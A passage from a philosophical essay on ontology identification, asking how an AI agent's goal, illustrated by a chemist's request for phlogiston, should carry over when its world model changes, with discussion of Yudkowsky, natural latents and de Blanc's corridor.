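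But suppose the chemist was a collector who wanted phlogiston for its own sake. Then he had no further purpose for the agent to consult. If he is still alive, the agent can tell him about oxygen and ask what to do. He might have an answer ready, or he might have to make up his mind. If he has to make up his mind, his answer decides what the agent should do from now on, but it doesn't report what he had meant all along.

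The main published argument that such cases involve a choice is Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines that people value warmth in the world for its own sake, and then discover that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. One person concludes that there is no real warmth and stops caring about it, while another concludes that warmth is made of moving particles and keeps valuing it. Neither wants to change after settling on a view, so Yudkowsky says that a confused person cannot use the desire to be consistent to decide which of the two to become. He recommends the second as a default because the first seems to demand something strange of the universe. He presents this as a claim about what people should do, and he thinks "There is really no such thing as heat!" is also a recommendation about what to value.

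*Ontology identification* supports the same side with the example of carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that redefines carbon by its six protons will count diamonds made of carbon-14, but one that also requires six neutrons will not. The original goal did not mention neutrons, so either redefinition involves a decision about what is valuable. The article compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities of people.

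Yudkowsky's argument shows that several outcomes are stable, but not that they are all acceptable readings of the original goal. An agent that responded to modern chemistry by dropping phlogiston and making paperclips could also have a stable goal, but nobody would call it a translation of the old one. Consistency does not determine which readings are acceptable, but the designer's purposes or the way people used the word might. To show that the outcome is chosen, someone would have to argue that these don't do so either. Stich's and Papineau's arguments about indeterminate reference could show this for some words, but Yudkowsky does not take the further step of applying them to an agent's goal.

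Yudkowsky also discusses what to do if a mistaken theory shaped the goal itself. Someone who had come to believe that caloric made warmth good could look for the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Or they could go back to what they liked before they heard of caloric and attach that to the new physics, which he calls "rewind and rescue". For the chemist with the papers, rewinding means forgetting about phlogiston and asking for air in which nothing burns. This looks like discovery because the chemist had a reason for the goal that did not depend on the mistake.

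Rewinding is not always so attractive. Yudkowsky mentions that Christian beliefs about souls seem to have helped turn people against slavery. Many people who no longer hold those beliefs would still want to keep some of the convictions that came from them. He lists several policies for choosing which convictions to keep and says each is self-consistent. So even someone who accepts that goals should follow the designer's deeper purposes may have to decide how far back to rewind.

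On the other side, the translation theorems are the best published evidence that some outcomes can be discovered. If a goal depends on a natural latent, any agent whose world model meets the theorems' conditions can work out how well the goal is being met, even if its designers did not foresee that model. Wentworth and Lorell were writing about concepts in general, so using their result against Stich's pragmatism about what exists extends it. The argument works best for a goal like keeping the air spent. It does not work for the collector, and it does not show that a goal ought to follow the quantity rather than the supposed substance.

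If every reasonable rule for translating the agent's goal into its new world model recommends the same action, the agent doesn't have to choose between the rules. This is like Papineau's condition for harmless imprecision, in which a term refers to the same thing however its definition is completed. In de Blanc's corridor, the last square and the sensor reading both identify the right end, so it doesn't matter which one the designer had in mind. The diamond maker doesn't need to decide whether carbon-14 counts while it has plenty of ordinary carbon to work with. An agent needs less agreement between rules than a theory of reference does, because two rules can assign different referents to a word and still rank the available actions in the same order.

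In the phlogiston case, most of the rules favour heating both pieces: De Blanc's map, the rule that picks de-oxygenated air, the natural-latent translation, and the description rule with a little doubt left over. Only the oxygen rule favours heating neither. If that rule is unreasonable, an agent with any doubt left doesn't have to choose between the remaining rules, because they all favour heating both pieces.

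There is a fair case against the oxygen rule. It reverses the agent's old ranking of the three actions, and it implies that the air chemists considered full of phlogiston contained none, while fresh air was full of it. A defender can answer that people often reverse their plans when they learn more. Doctors once bled patients to cure them, and stopped when they found out that it did harm, but their goal was still to cure. Lewis's preference for natural referents might even favour the oxygen rule, since oxygen is a single element and de-oxygenated air is a mixture.

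But the doctors could recognise a healthy patient without knowing whether bleeding worked. The agent could recognise phlogiston only by the tests that the oxygen rule reverses. This makes the rule hard to accept as a reading of the chemist's instructions, even if it is a good account of Stahl's word. It doesn't answer the collector, who might say on hearing about oxygen that he had only ever wanted phlogiston in the vessel, and that the agent might as well not heat the metal.

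The designer may be able to settle some of this in advance. A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* proposed giving an agent a deliberately incomplete first model that never changes. The agent would always calculate its utility in that model, and could adopt a new theory only if the theory came with a map back to it. The phlogiston chemist could write into the model that air becomes spent as metals turn into calx, and leave out what metals weigh and whether anything leaves them. Modern chemistry would then fit the model. If he also wrote that a metal always gets lighter when it turns into calx, modern chemistry would not fit, and the agent could never adopt it.
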